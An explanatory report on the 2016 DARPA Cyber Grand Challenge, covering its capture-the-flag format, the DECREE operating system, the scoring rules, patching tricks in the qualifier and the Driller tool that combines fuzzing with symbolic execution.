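# The 2016 DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge as a test of automated, machine-scored hacking

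## What the Cyber Grand Challenge was

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest in automated hacking that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, ran between 2013 and 2016. In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven computers competed for a little over nine hours, and another computer acted as referee. The competitors searched for security flaws in programs written for the contest, used those flaws to attack one another, and repaired their own copies of the programs. The rules forbade human help. A system named Mayhem won, and from 5 to 7 August it competed against fourteen human teams at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, where it finished last.

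DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge because software flaws took too long to repair. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects web traffic, sat in servers around the world for nearly two and a half years before a fix circulated in the spring of 2014. DARPA estimated in *Top Teams’ Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016) that critical flaws like this went unrepaired for ten months on average, because experts still found and fixed them largely by hand. Most automatic defences also depended on experts. Virus scanners and intrusion detectors worked from signatures, small pieces of knowledge about known threats written by human analysts. DARPA (2014) asked in its contest rules for machines that would produce such knowledge themselves, with "reasoning abilities exceeding those of human experts". It called such a machine a cyber reasoning system, meaning software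 and hardware that finds, proves and patches flaws without human help.

### Why DARPA copied a game

Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking contest in which teams attack and defend deliberately flawed programs for points. The flag is usually a piece of secret data. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which ran DEF CON's contest at the time, describes two common forms in its blog post *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). In the "jeopardy" form, each team works through a list of separate puzzles. In the attack-and-defence form, which DEF CON traditionally used for its finals, every team runs its own copy of the same flawed services and must protect them while breaking into the other teams' copies.

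Mike Walker, the DARPA manager who launched the programme, had once been on a team that qualified for the DEF CON final. He also had a theoretical reason for borrowing the format, which he explained in slides for prospective competitors in November 2013. Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice had proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, what it will do when it runs. Whether software is secure is a question of this kind, so a referee cannot simply inspect seven repaired programs and announce which is the safest. Walker instead had the competitors test one another, and a repair counted as good until a rival broke it. DARPA declined to define a software flaw. Under its rules, a competitor proved a flaw by sending the program an input that had an effect the referee's instruments could detect.

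In *Machine vs. Machine*, a talk of August 2015, Walker also compared the contest to computer chess. The first all-computer chess tournament took place in 1970, when no program could challenge a strong player, and Walker credited the machines' separate league with a burst of invention that eventually led to Deep Blue. He said that the first automated defenders would likewise be unable to compete meaningfully with expert analysts, and that the contest would give them "a league of their own". Chess has fixed rules and a known set of legal moves, which weakens the comparison with cyber defence. Walker seems to have recognised this, since he said a month before the final that nobody yet knew whether automating the kind of reasoning that cyber defence requires "makes conceptual sense".

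### One flaw, from crash to patch

One of the first sample programs that DARPA gave competitors is a small example of what they had to work on. A West Point cadet wrote it as his first program in C. It reads a line of text and reports whether the line is a palindrome. The mistake in it is that it sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the text but reads up to 128 bytes at a time, according to Lunge Technology's *Qualifying Event Style Sample Challenge*, a page in the contest's archive.

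Each competing system received a binary, a compiled program without its source code, and had to work out what the program did and find its flaws from the processor instructions alone.

The flaw here is a buffer overflow. The 64 bytes are in the stack, a region of memory that also holds the return address, the place in the program the processor goes back to when it finishes its current task. A short word fits in the space, and the program answers properly. A line of 128 letter A's runs past the end and overwrites the return address, and the processor then tries to fetch its next instruction from a meaningless address made of A's. Normally it finds nothing usable there, and the operating system stops the program, which is called a crash.

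An exploit takes more care. The attacker works out which of the surplus letters land on the return address and replaces them with an address he chooses, perhaps that of instructions sent in the same line. The program then runs the code at that address. A patch is a replacement binary that removes or blocks the flaw, in this case by reading no more than 64 bytes.

DARPA required exploits in a fixed format, called a proof of vulnerability, and the referee ran and judged them automatically. In the qualifying round, causing the right kind of crash was enough, but in the final an exploit had to show control over the program or reveal part of its secret memory. Because a program that ignores all input can't be exploited, DARPA also used pollers, automated clients that checked whether a patched service still did what the original did.

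Before the qualifier, competitors who had crashed the toy palindrome program by typing in a long string found that the same string had no effect in the official proof format, according to a question in DARPA's *Event FAQ*. This happened because the proof could close the connection before the program had read the string.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Fuzzing means running a program on very many altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs and changes them more or less at random. Better fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached, and make further variants of the inputs that reached new parts. A fuzzer would crash the palindrome program almost at once, because any long enough line does so. If the program required a four-byte password before reaching the flaw, a random guess would be right about once in 4.3 billion tries,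 so the fuzzer would hardly ever get that far. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), a finalist's account of its own system, says that fuzzing generally copes with fairly large programs but struggles to get past difficult checks.

Symbolic execution treats a program's input as unknowns, as in algebra, and solves for values that drive the program down a chosen path. The tool follows the program's instructions and records, at each branch, what must be true of the input for the program to go one way or the other. A constraint solver then computes an input that satisfies all the conditions along the chosen path. For the solver, the four-byte password is a single equation. The method becomes impractical when there are too many paths. Each branch can double the number, so thirty branches in a row can produce more than a billion. Team Shellphish found symbolic execution too slow to use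 alone on a large program, so the team used it to get the fuzzer past checks where it had stuck. The team found static analysis, which examines code without running it, of little use because it produces a warning but no input that triggers the flaw.

### Steps and whole tasks

A crash is the clearest example of a checkable subtask, a step whose success a machine can confirm quickly and with little computation, because anyone who doubts the crash can run the input again. Fuzzing depends entirely on such checks, since nearly all of its guesses are worthless and a fast test has to pick out the useful few. An exploit in the referee's format is also checkable, but a patch is only partly so. Pollers can reveal that the patch broke something, and rerunning a known exploit can show that it now fails, but no number of tests can establish that the flaw is gone.

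Whole-task skill is the ability to carry a task from start to finish, including choosing what to work on, connecting the steps and handling surprises. Legitimate Business Syndicate called the DEF CON final a test of time management and creativity as well as hacking technique. A team has to decide whether a half-working exploit is worth another hour of work, or whether a patch is worth the harm it does to the service, and it may never learn whether it chose well. The puzzle of the proof that closed its connection too early also tested this skill, because the crash was easy and the hard part was converting it from one format to another.

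Team Shellphish wrote that, before the contest, automated tools captured only some of a hacker's skills and people used them as aids. Because the contest removed people, competitors had to automate the rest of the work too, including deciding what to submit and when. The 2016 events therefore bear on the general question of how much of a task remains to be automated when machines can do its checkable subtasks.

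### From 104 teams to seven

DARPA announced the challenge on 22 October 2013 and held its kick-off on 3 June 2014, when 35 teams had signed up. The number rose to 104 that year. Most entered on an open track and funded themselves, while DARPA funded seven from the start. After two rehearsals, 28 teams took part in the qualifier on 3 June 2015, in which the machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. DARPA (2015) compared this with a typical contest for human experts, which involves about ten programs in 48 hours. The machines therefore faced about 26 times as many programs per hour, though this ratio doesn't account for how hard each program was.

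Seven teams qualified for the final, and each received $750,000 to prepare. They ranged from a large defence contractor to a two-person team of a professor and a postdoctoral researcher.

| System | Team | Makers | Track | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | Start-up founded by Carnegie Mellon University security researchers | Funded | $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx | The software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | Funded | $1 million |
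| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | Graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara | Open | $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | Engineers from Raytheon | Open | None |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | Team affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley | Funded | None |
| Jima | CSDS | A professor and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Idaho | Open | None |
| Crspy | disekt | Four regular CTF players working from a technology incubator in Athens, Georgia | Open | None |

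The final began at 9 a.m. Las Vegas time and ran for 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem's victory was official the next morning, but DARPA (2016) did not confirm third place until 7 August. By then Mayhem was already playing the human teams in a match of roughly 48 hours. As that match started, Walker said, "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

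### DECREE, an operating system with seven calls

The contest programs ran on DECREE (DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment), an operating system that existed only for that purpose. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which organised the DEF CON contest, introduced it to human players in *What is DECREE?* (2016) as a version of Linux that was less useful in general but had some excellent properties for a hacking competition.

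DECREE's main property was that it could do very little. To do anything outside its own memory, a program makes requests to the operating system, known as system calls, and an analysis tool has to know what every call does. Ordinary Linux has several hundred system calls, while DECREE had seven: stop, send data, receive data, wait for a connection to become ready, allocate memory, free memory and get random numbers. It had no files and, according to *cb multios*, a later adaptation of the contest programs to ordinary computers, no threads, signals, shared memory or standard C library. DARPA chose the familiar 32-bit x86 processor so that as many teams as possible could take part.

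Behaviour in DECREE was also repeatable. Given the same starting conditions and input, a program executed the same instructions in the same order and produced the same output. This is very useful for fuzzing, because any difference between two runs must come from the change in input. Programs that used random numbers could still vary between runs, so Team Shellphish replaced those numbers with constants during fuzzing.

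Another reason DARPA made the contest software incompatible with all existing software was to prevent teams from loading their machines beforehand with human knowledge about web servers or mail systems. Each program communicated in a protocol its author had invented, so the machines had to gather all their information about it during the event.

The contest left out files and much else that real hacking involves. A real intruder chooses a target, finds out what software it runs, and often gets in with a stolen password or through an insecure setting. Once inside, the intruder reads documents, installs something that will survive a restart, and moves on to the next machine. In the contest, the referee assigned the targets. Each connection got a fresh copy of the program, which was discarded when the connection closed, and the programs could not open connections of their own. The operating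 system was off limits. The planted flaws were memory errors in C and related languages, and competitors did not have to do anything with a flaw after proving it.

The flaws were fairly realistic. DARPA drew on a standard industry catalogue of software weaknesses, and according to Lunge Technology's *Overview of released samples*, one early sample recreated a notorious hole in Microsoft Windows. A challenge set, the contest's term for one flawed service, could consist of several binaries that passed messages to each other, so not all the programs were as simple as the palindrome detector.

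Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the day, because it let them concentrate on analysing programs instead of imitating a complicated operating system. They had built one of the better machines and had no obvious reason to play down its achievements, so their view is fairly strong evidence that the 2016 results would not have carried over to ordinary software. However, this does not explain why Mayhem, the winning machine, lost to human teams at DEF CON that year. The organisers had moved their whole contest onto DECREE, a system designed for machines, so that Mayhem could enter.

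## How the referee scored attack and defence

The human teams at DEF CON adopted DARPA's rules of play along with its operating system. DARPA had written those rules for a contest without human judges, in which seven machines would submit so many exploits and patches that only another machine could score them. In *House Rules*, several of the organisers (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explain that the scoring had to treat every technical method alike, discourage teams from colluding, imitate the pressures on real security products, and never depend on an expert's opinion.

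### One challenge set, round by round

Each of the final's 96 rounds lasted at least 240 seconds, with an unscored break of at least 30 seconds after it. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) illustrates the timetable with an imaginary challenge set that enters the game in round 10.

In round 10 every team downloads the same binaries, and an identical copy starts running on each team's server. Pollers begin using it at once, while the competing machines look for the flaw. Suppose one machine finds it within the round and submits an exploit. The referee runs all exploits, so the attacker never connects to a rival's server. From round 11, the referee runs this exploit against each opponent the attacker named, trying up to ten times a round for at most 15 seconds a try, and one success is enough.

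A defender under attack saw most of the network traffic to its server, with the exploit mixed in among the pollers' harmless requests. If it submitted a patch in round 11, the service was down for round 12. During that round the service answered no pollers, no exploit could hit it, and the defender scored nothing for it. The patch went live in round 13, two rounds after submission, whereas an exploit took effect after one. Patches for a brand-new service were delayed further, so one submitted in round 10 would also have had to wait until round 13. A machine that found a flaw immediately therefore had at least one round in which nobody could have patched it.

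Price and colleagues say that the lost round imitated the effect of real-world downtime. It also discouraged teams from constantly replacing their programs as a form of defence, and gave opponents time to examine each new version.

A challenge set stayed in play for at least ten rounds, and the machines got no advance notice of when it would be removed. DARPA allowed for 30 sets at once, but most rounds had 15, according to fuzyll (2016), a pseudonymous security analyst who worked through the published scores. Points in the final were counted by set-round, meaning one challenge set scored in one round. By fuzyll's figures, the final had 1,422 set-rounds.

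### Two kinds of proof

The final accepted two kinds of proof, both more demanding than the crash that had been enough in the qualifier.

A Type 1 proof shows control over the processor. A processor keeps the values it is working with in small slots called registers. One of these, the instruction pointer, holds the address of the next instruction. The exploit and the referee agree at run time on one value for the instruction pointer and another for a second register, and the exploit must then make the program crash with both values in place.

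The line of A's that crashed the palindrome program would fail this test, because it always puts the same address into the instruction pointer. The exploit has to put the agreed address there and the second value into the other register. An attacker who can do both is usually close to running his own code, and the organisers used Type 1 as a stand-in for that kind of attack.

A Type 2 proof showed that an exploit could read secret data. Heartbleed was a flaw of this kind, since it let attackers read a server's private memory without taking control of the server. The referee represented secrets with a page of 4,096 random bytes, which it placed at the same address in every program's memory and changed for each new connection. DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary* explains that the exploit had to report any four consecutive bytes from this page. Crashing the program did not reveal these bytes,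 and bytes from an earlier connection were no longer valid.

A machine could also try to guess the bytes. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, and a page of 4,096 bytes contains 4,093 runs of four, so a random guess had roughly one chance in a million of matching one of them. One team's machine sent such guesses whenever it had no working exploit, and Price and colleagues report that one was correct. With ten tries a round against six opponents on about fifteen services, a machine could make some 85,000 guesses over the whole final, which would give it about a one in twelve chance of at least one hit. The rules did not penalise failed exploits, but that team's machine lost points at least twice by replacing a working exploit with a guess.

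The obvious defence against Type 2 proofs was a patch that wiped the secret page. To prevent this, DARPA encouraged authors to write programs that needed the page to work normally, for example as a list of passwords or the plan of a maze. The pollers had the page's contents and could check that the program still used them properly, so a patch that wiped the page would fail their tests.

### The formula

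At the end of each round, the referee calculated a score for every team on every challenge set:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the team's own copy of the service still worked and how much slower or larger a patch had made it. Security was 2 if no opponent had exploited that copy during the round and 1 if at least one had. Evaluation, the score for attack, was 1 plus the share of the six opponents whose copies the team had exploited, so exploiting two of them gave 1 + 2/6, or 1.33. A team's final total was the sum of its scores over all set-rounds.

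| What happened in the round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team did nothing, nobody exploited its copy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Team did nothing, an opponent exploited its copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Copy safe, team exploited two of six opponents | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 267 |
| Copy safe, team exploited all six | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Copy exploited, team exploited all six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 200 |
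| Service down for a patch | 0 | any | any | 0 |

The organisers multiplied the three parts so that no team could win by being good at only one of them, which made a team's attack score depend on its own defence. A machine that broke into all six rivals scored nothing if its own copy was down. If a rival broke into its copy in the same round, it scored no more than an idle machine that nobody had attacked. This second case was a danger because each victim received the attacking traffic and could try to copy the exploit and send it back.

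Patching could also lose a machine points. If nobody was attacking a service, patching it lost 200 points for the round of downtime and gained nothing. If the service was attacked every round, the downtime lost 100 points, and a patch that worked gained 100 in each round afterwards. Machines had to choose when to patch, and one that never patched could still score well under the formula.

The security score depended on the attackers as much as on the defender. In the qualifier, DARPA had also tested patches against exploits written by the programs' authors, but in the final it used only the competitors' exploits. Price and colleagues explain that the program authors' exploits would probably have stopped working once teams began changing the binaries. Competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets. On the other 62, every running copy got full marks for security, even though each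 program had at least one flaw that its author had planted.

### Patches in full view

DARPA showed every patch to all the opponents, a practice it called consensus evaluation. While a service was down for a patch, the other six machines could download the new binary, and they could also see any rules the team had written to filter its network traffic. Walker's principle was that a repair counts as good until a rival breaks it, so rivals needed a fair chance to try. Team Shellphish adds that this openness stopped teams from patching by merely moving things around in memory and hoping the attacker would not notice.

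The practice also let machines copy each other. When Legitimate Business Syndicate explained the same rules to the human teams at DEF CON, it described a hypothetical team that takes a rival's patch because it is smaller and faster than its own. Some finalists objected to this copying, and several put back doors into their patches. A back door is a hidden way in that only its maker knows, so a machine that adopted the patch would have given a competitor control of its service. No machine in the final used a rival's back-doored program.

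Analysing a rival's patch had its own risks. After the qualifier, one team told DARPA that some competitors' patched binaries disrupted its analysis software, and asked for protection against this in the final. DARPA answered, "No." Team Shellphish found it easy to write binaries that crashed an analysis tool or made it use too much memory and time to be useful. Because no human was allowed to restart anything, such a crash could have ended a machine's contest. Shellphish therefore ran its heavier analysis only on the original programs, and examined rivals' patches just enough to adjust an existing exploit when addresses had moved. It knew of no other team that had risked a deeper analysis of rivals' patches.

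One team added a decoy buffer overflow to most of its patches. The flaw was easy to find and looked easy to exploit, but the program could reach the flawed code only when it ran on hardware other than the contest's. It checked this with a processor instruction that gave different results on the contest machines and on ordinary analysis systems. Several opponents were fooled and spent their attacks on a flaw that could not be triggered in the contest. DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), the referees' diary of the final, also records a program in round 56 that ran normally in the contest but would not run in the public version of DECREE.

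Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced. Judging by Team Shellphish's account, this is more likely because hardly anyone looked closely than because the patches were good. Consensus evaluation relied on opponents to test patches thoroughly, but the rules allowed teams to make that testing dangerous.

### Measuring what a patch cost

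Availability was the lower of two marks, one for functionality and one for performance. Functionality depended on the share of polls that the service passed. Each program's author had to supply a generator that could produce at least a million different polls, and could set it to test more of the program's features as the final went on. A patch that broke a feature might therefore pass for several rounds before a poll tested it.

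The performance score depended on how much the patched program's memory use, processor time, elapsed time and file size had increased over the original's. The referee divided the increase in file size by four, then used only the largest of the four figures. A figure of up to 5 per cent carried no penalty, so file size could grow by 20 per cent before it affected the score. Beyond that, the score fell faster than in direct proportion to the increase.

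DARPA did not tell competitors how fast the score fell. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) contains a cryptographic hash of the scoring formula, which could later prove that nobody had altered the formula but did not reveal it. Teams had to infer the penalty from practice games against a "sparring partner" that DARPA ran. According to Team Shellphish, these games came at unannounced times and usually lasted about five rounds. In the trials of March 2016, the feedback was wrong for a while because, as DARPA admitted, its software set a maximum on the performance values it reported when it should have set a minimum.

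DARPA kept the details secret partly to stop teams from gaming the score. Price and colleagues came to regret this. They had hoped that penalties for extra memory and processor time would encourage small, precise repairs, but that could only work if teams knew what was being measured. Some teams guessed wrong. Team Shellphish found its own measurements so unreliable that during the final it stopped testing its patches for speed and waited for the referee's feedback, which came only after a patch had caused a round of downtime.

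The referee counted memory in pages, and some contest programs were so small that using one extra page could reduce availability to zero. To soften this, the organisers padded every binary with a PDF document and a routine that performed a calculation on it, neither of which the service needed. Teams could discover the padding before the final and delete it, and many patched programs ended up using fewer resources than the originals. Teams could use the freed resources for generic protections, which make a program harder to exploit without anyone having to find its flaw. The performance penalty was meant partly to discourage such protections, and on these small programs it partly failed to do so.

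### Identical programs, different marks

The scores for the second round, which DARPA numbered round 1, show that the measurements also contained errors. Under DARPA's timetable, no patch or filter could have gone live yet, so all seven teams were running identical programs. fuzyll found no successful exploit in that round, so every team should have scored 200 points on each of the 13 challenge sets, or 2,600 in total. Rubeus did, but the other six scored between 2,575 and 2,583. Mechanical Phish had the lowest total, and the gap between it and Rubeus was equivalent to about one percentage point of availability.

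This error is small but strange, because the referee did not penalise the first 5 per cent of any increase. An untouched program could lose points only if the referee measured it as more than 5 per cent worse than itself, or if it failed some polls, perhaps by answering too late. Round 1 was also the first round in which the referee ran exploits, and the extra load from failed attacks may have slowed some servers. Whatever the cause, the teams had not changed their programs, so their marks should not have differed.

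The error could have mattered, because a difference of 25 points in each of 96 rounds would total 2,400, close to the 2,693-point margin by which Mechanical Phish beat Rubeus to third place and $750,000. There is no reason to think the error was this steady, and in round 1 it favoured Rubeus. Team Shellphish nevertheless complained that marks for identical, unpatched binaries varied significantly.

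Elapsed time was especially hard to measure. Some services finished so quickly that a slight delay in the operating system or the network changed their times by a large percentage. Price and colleagues say that they got repeatable timings only after moving all the contest's equipment to the FreeBSD operating system and tuning it carefully. They now advise other organisers not to use elapsed time. They had included it to penalise teams for slow network filters, since they expected machines to move much of their defensive work into the filters. But nobody could estimate the penalty in advance, and Team Shellphish says that only two teams used the filters.

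### Cross-talk between services

All of a team's services ran on one server behind one filtering device, so a problem with one service could lower the scores of the others. One team discovered this before the final, when its filter rules overloaded the device and slowed every service behind it. The team asked DARPA for a separate device for each challenge set. DARPA refused, arguing that real defenders also have to deal with shared equipment.

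This is a fair point about realism, but the scoring gave misleading feedback. One machine had a rule to restore the original binary if a patch got poor marks. Sometimes an unrelated service on the same server used so much processor time that everything else slowed down. The low marks correctly reflected the slowdown, but the machine attributed them to its patches, which worked perfectly, and put the flawed programs back.

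After another team's exploit had stolen the secret bytes and scored, it sent the victim's program into an endless loop, which used up processor time that the victim's other services on the same server needed. Price and colleagues call this a "Type 3 PoV" and a clever hack. The rules limited how often a team could attack so that nobody could cripple a rival by flooding it with traffic, but a single successful exploit could get round the limit. The organisers never worked out whether the loops cost anyone points. They thought it plausible, since at least two teams had badly slowed their own services by submitting faulty patches.

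### Rerunning the exploits

The test for exploits was much more clear-cut, as a dispute after the final showed. A separate verification team reran the exploits and, on the morning of 5 August, reported a discrepancy that affected third and fourth place. Exploits against five challenge sets had failed every time in the final but succeeded every time in the rerun.

The referees reconstructed the rounds in question, checked their logs, and confirmed that the exploits had submitted incorrect secret bytes. The verification team then discovered that its own system had been testing some exploits against the wrong binaries. The team found another bug the next day and finished its work late on 6 August, Las Vegas time, so DARPA did not confirm third place until 7 August.

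The referees could reconstruct a round because DARPA had made even the random numbers repeatable. All of them, including the secret bytes, came from a single starting value. DARPA calculated this value from phrases supplied by the seven teams and a phrase of its own that it had committed to beforehand, so that no one could choose the result. With the right binary and the same starting value, the referees could check whether an exploit produced the correct four bytes.

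A similar dispute over a patch would have been much harder to settle, because even if the referees had repeated the polls and timings, they would still have had to decide whether a slow answer came from the patch, the network or another service on the same server.

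## The 2015 qualifier and patches that passed without fixing the flaw

Refereeing was easier in the qualifier of 3 June 2015 because the competitors could not attack each other. Each of the 28 systems worked alone for 24 hours on the same 131 programs, and could submit a crash, a patch or both for each program. Price and colleagues say the event approximated a single round of the final. Some programs came with a short recording of network traffic, from which a system could work out what the program was for.

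The rules on human help were also looser. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), members of Team Shellphish, write in *Mechanical Phish* that people could watch and restart their machines but could not use anything they learned from the programs. The team was lucky that restarts were allowed, because it had built its system in two and a half weeks and, by its own account, the system "crashed more than the binaries it was supposed to crash".

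To prove a flaw, a system only had to send an input that crashed the original program with a memory fault or an illegal instruction. This made attack easier than in the final, but defence was stricter in one respect, because a patch had to prevent the crash and earned no credit for just making it impossible to exploit.

### The qualifier's formula

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Portal Info* (2014) lists a version of the scoring document dated 7 July 2014, so teams had almost eleven months before the qualifier to design their systems around it. The score for each program was availability × security × evaluation, as in the final, but the terms had different definitions.

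Availability was scored much as in the final, except that elapsed time did not count. The first 10 per cent of any increase in memory or processor time carried no penalty, and a patch that doubled either scored zero.

Security depended on reference exploits, which were inputs that the programs' authors had prepared to trigger the flaws they had planted:

security = 0 if the patch blocked none of the reference exploits

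security = 1 + ½ × (R + C) otherwise

R was the share of the reference exploits that the patch blocked. C was 1 if the patch also blocked every crash that other teams had submitted for the program, and 0 if it did not. Evaluation was 2 if the team had crashed the original program and 1 if it had not.

| What the team submitted | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
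| A crash, and a patch that blocked everything | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only a patch, which blocked everything | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only a patch, which blocked one of two reference exploits and failed against a rival's crash | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Only a crash | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The original program, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Because the organisers were worried about cheating, they gave a patch no credit for blocking other teams' crashes unless it also stopped at least one reference exploit. The qualifier was online and open to many teams, so a competitor could have registered several fake teams and had them submit crashes that only its main team knew how to block.

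The formula favoured defence. A system would have scored half the maximum if it patched every program perfectly without ever finding a flaw, but zero if it crashed every program and patched none. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that one of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its patches underperformed. Their own system crashed 42 programs and prevented crashes in 49, so it must have protected at least seven programs in which it had found no flaw.

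Together, the 28 teams found flaws in more than 99 of the 131 programs, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate. In the final, seven systems with another year of development proved flaws in only 20 of 82 challenge sets. The two results aren't directly comparable because the final had different programs and fewer teams, but its requirement for a working exploit probably explains much of the drop.

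### Three patches that left the flaw in place

Team Shellphish later examined other teams' patches and found that at least one qualifying team had used a very crude method. Whenever this team's system found a crash, it replaced the crashing instruction with a call to DECREE's stop function, so that the program exited in an orderly way, which did not count as a crash. The patch also cut off legitimate users whose requests reached that instruction, and it failed every poll that reached it. If few polls did, the patch reduced availability only slightly. The method earned what Team Shellphish calls a "non-negligible score" for disabling code that crashed.

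Team Shellphish had two methods of its own. The first, Fidget, needed no knowledge of the flaw. The team had written it for ordinary capture-the-flag contests before DARPA announced the challenge. Fidget relied on exploits making exact assumptions about where things are in memory. Each function has its own part of the stack, called a stack frame, which holds its variables and return address. Fidget enlarged the frame with unused space so that an overflow would land in the padding.

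In the palindrome program, for example, the line of 128 A's would overflow its 64-byte buffer into the padding, leaving the return address intact. The team often inserted thousands of bytes of padding into a single stack frame, betting that whoever prepared an exploit would not have made it hundreds of bytes longer than necessary.

Fidget had trouble telling where one variable ended and the next began, because a compiled program doesn't mark the boundaries. If it put padding inside what was really a single list, the program broke, sometimes so badly that almost any input would crash it. So the team added a safe mode, which left the variables next to each other and put padding only between them and the return address.

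The second method, CGrex, needed an input that crashed the program. It ran the program on that input in an emulator that recorded each instruction, which identified the one where the program crashed. It then worked out how that instruction calculated the memory address it tried to use, for example as four times the value in a register plus two. Just before the instruction, CGrex inserted code that made the same calculation and checked whether the program could use that address. If it could not, the program stopped cleanly. CGrex repeated the process until none of the known inputs crashed the program.

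DECREE had no system call for checking an address, so CGrex repurposed two other calls. One was the call for random numbers, which writes the number of bytes it has produced to an address the program supplies. If that address is unusable, the operating system returns an error, and CGrex's code checked for that error.

With a CGrex patch, the A's would still overwrite the palindrome program's return address, but the inserted code would detect that the new address was unusable and stop the program just before it crashed. The connection would end either way, so this would make hardly any difference to the person who sent the line. But the referee would count the patch as successful because the program hadn't crashed.

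### What an adaptive attacker could do

Fidget would be the easiest of the three to defeat, because an attacker who has the patched binary can find the new distance to the return address and send a longer input. It would give lasting protection only where the program limits how much it reads. The palindrome program never reads more than 128 bytes at a time, so enough padding would protect its return address without fixing the mistake.

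A more careful exploit would get past CGrex. Its check stops the program only if an address is unusable, and an attacker can supply a usable one. DECREE allowed programs to run instructions stored in the stack, so an attacker could send instructions and point the return address at them. The secret page that machines had to read in the final was ordinary readable memory, so CGrex's check would have let an exploit read it.

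The patch that replaced the crashing instruction with a stop would probably resist attack best, because the program ends there whatever the attacker sends. The attacker would have to find another route to the flaw or exploit the damaged memory before the program reached the stop. Thorough polls are the better defence against this kind of patch, because they would show how much of the service it had disabled.

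Nobody could try these attacks in the qualifier. The reference exploits were fixed in advance, and competitors wrote their crashing inputs for the original programs because they never saw one another's patches. Team Shellphish says that hiding things from a prepared exploit was "extremely effective" under these conditions. Such a patch has some practical value, since it would stop an attacker who sends the same ready-made exploit to thousands of servers. But in the qualifier, a system could earn full marks for security without fixing the flaw.

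The final's rules addressed this by letting competitors download each other's patches and adjust their exploits. A proof also had to control the program or reveal secret data, so turning a crash into a clean exit was no longer rewarded. Team Shellphish still planned to use Fidget in the final because it could disrupt overflows from one variable into its neighbour, which none of the team's other defences addressed. The team dropped it at the last minute after finding a serious bug.

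However, the final scored patches only against competitors' exploits. fuzyll writes that the qualifier had an "oracle", a source of known flaws to score against, and asks how a contest can test automatic repair without one. He nevertheless thought the final's design was sound, since only a team with both a patch and a proof could score well consistently. Price and colleagues later wrote that keeping the reference exploits might have encouraged teams to defend their services and shown more of what the systems could do. Neither event could reliably detect both known flaws that a team had left open, which the qualifier tested for, and superficial patches, which the final could expose if a rival attacked them.

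### How Driller found crashes

Finding crashes left much less room for this kind of trick, because an input either crashes the original program or does not. Team Shellphish developed its combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution into a tool called Driller. Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016) describe the tool in *Driller* and test it on the qualifier's programs.

One example shows why Driller needs both fuzzing and symbolic execution. A program reads 100 characters and then a four-byte number. It reaches its flaw only if exactly 25 of the characters are B and the number has one particular value. Symbolic execution alone fails on the characters, because each one either is or isn't a B, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁰. Fuzzing alone can handle the characters, because inputs with more B's make the program behave differently and the fuzzer keeps those inputs to modify further.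 But it then gets stuck on the number, as it would on a four-byte password.

Driller begins with the fuzzer, a widely used program called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). AFL records each step a program takes from one basic block (a run of instructions with no branch inside it) to another. Driller treats AFL as stuck if it has tried a certain number of changes to an input without producing a new step. Driller allows more changes for longer inputs.

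Driller then takes the inputs that led AFL to something new and follows each one through the program symbolically. It first fixes every byte of the input to the value AFL used, so there is only one path to follow instead of an exploding number of them. At each branch, it checks whether going the other way would lead to a step AFL has not reached. If so, it lets the bytes vary, keeps the conditions the program has imposed along the path so far, and uses the solver to find an input that takes the other branch. In the example, this produces an input with 25 B's and the right number. AFL then resumes from the new input, and the cycle repeats until the program crashes or time runs out.

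One of the qualifier's programs, NRFIN_00017, needed three calls to the solver. It builds a model of an electrical system from a design that the user sends. AFL got stuck after 58 basic blocks because the program first expects a number that selects a mode, and accepts only 13980 or 809110. The solver supplied both numbers, but AFL soon got stuck at another check. After the second call, AFL explored 271 more blocks, mostly code that interprets the design. The third call found the exact codes for circuit components, such as 15 and 20 for two sizes of circuit breaker. AFL then crashed the program, after a total of about two and a quarter hours.

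### Driller on the qualifier's programs

Stephens and colleagues ran three experiments on 126 of the qualifier's 131 programs. They left out the five made up of several communicating binaries, which Driller could not handle. Each program got up to 24 hours and, in the runs that used fuzzing, four processor cores for AFL. Driller could also use a shared pool of 64 cores for symbolic execution across all the programs.

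| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| Fuzzing alone | 68 |
| Either method, run separately | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

AFL, the fuzzer, could produce 68 of Driller's 77 crashes alone. It could not crash the other 58 programs in the test. It got stuck on 41 of them, and on the other 17 it kept finding new behaviour but no crash. The solver produced useful new inputs for only 13 of the 41, and nine of those 13 then crashed. Six of the nine were programs that neither AFL nor the solver could crash alone.

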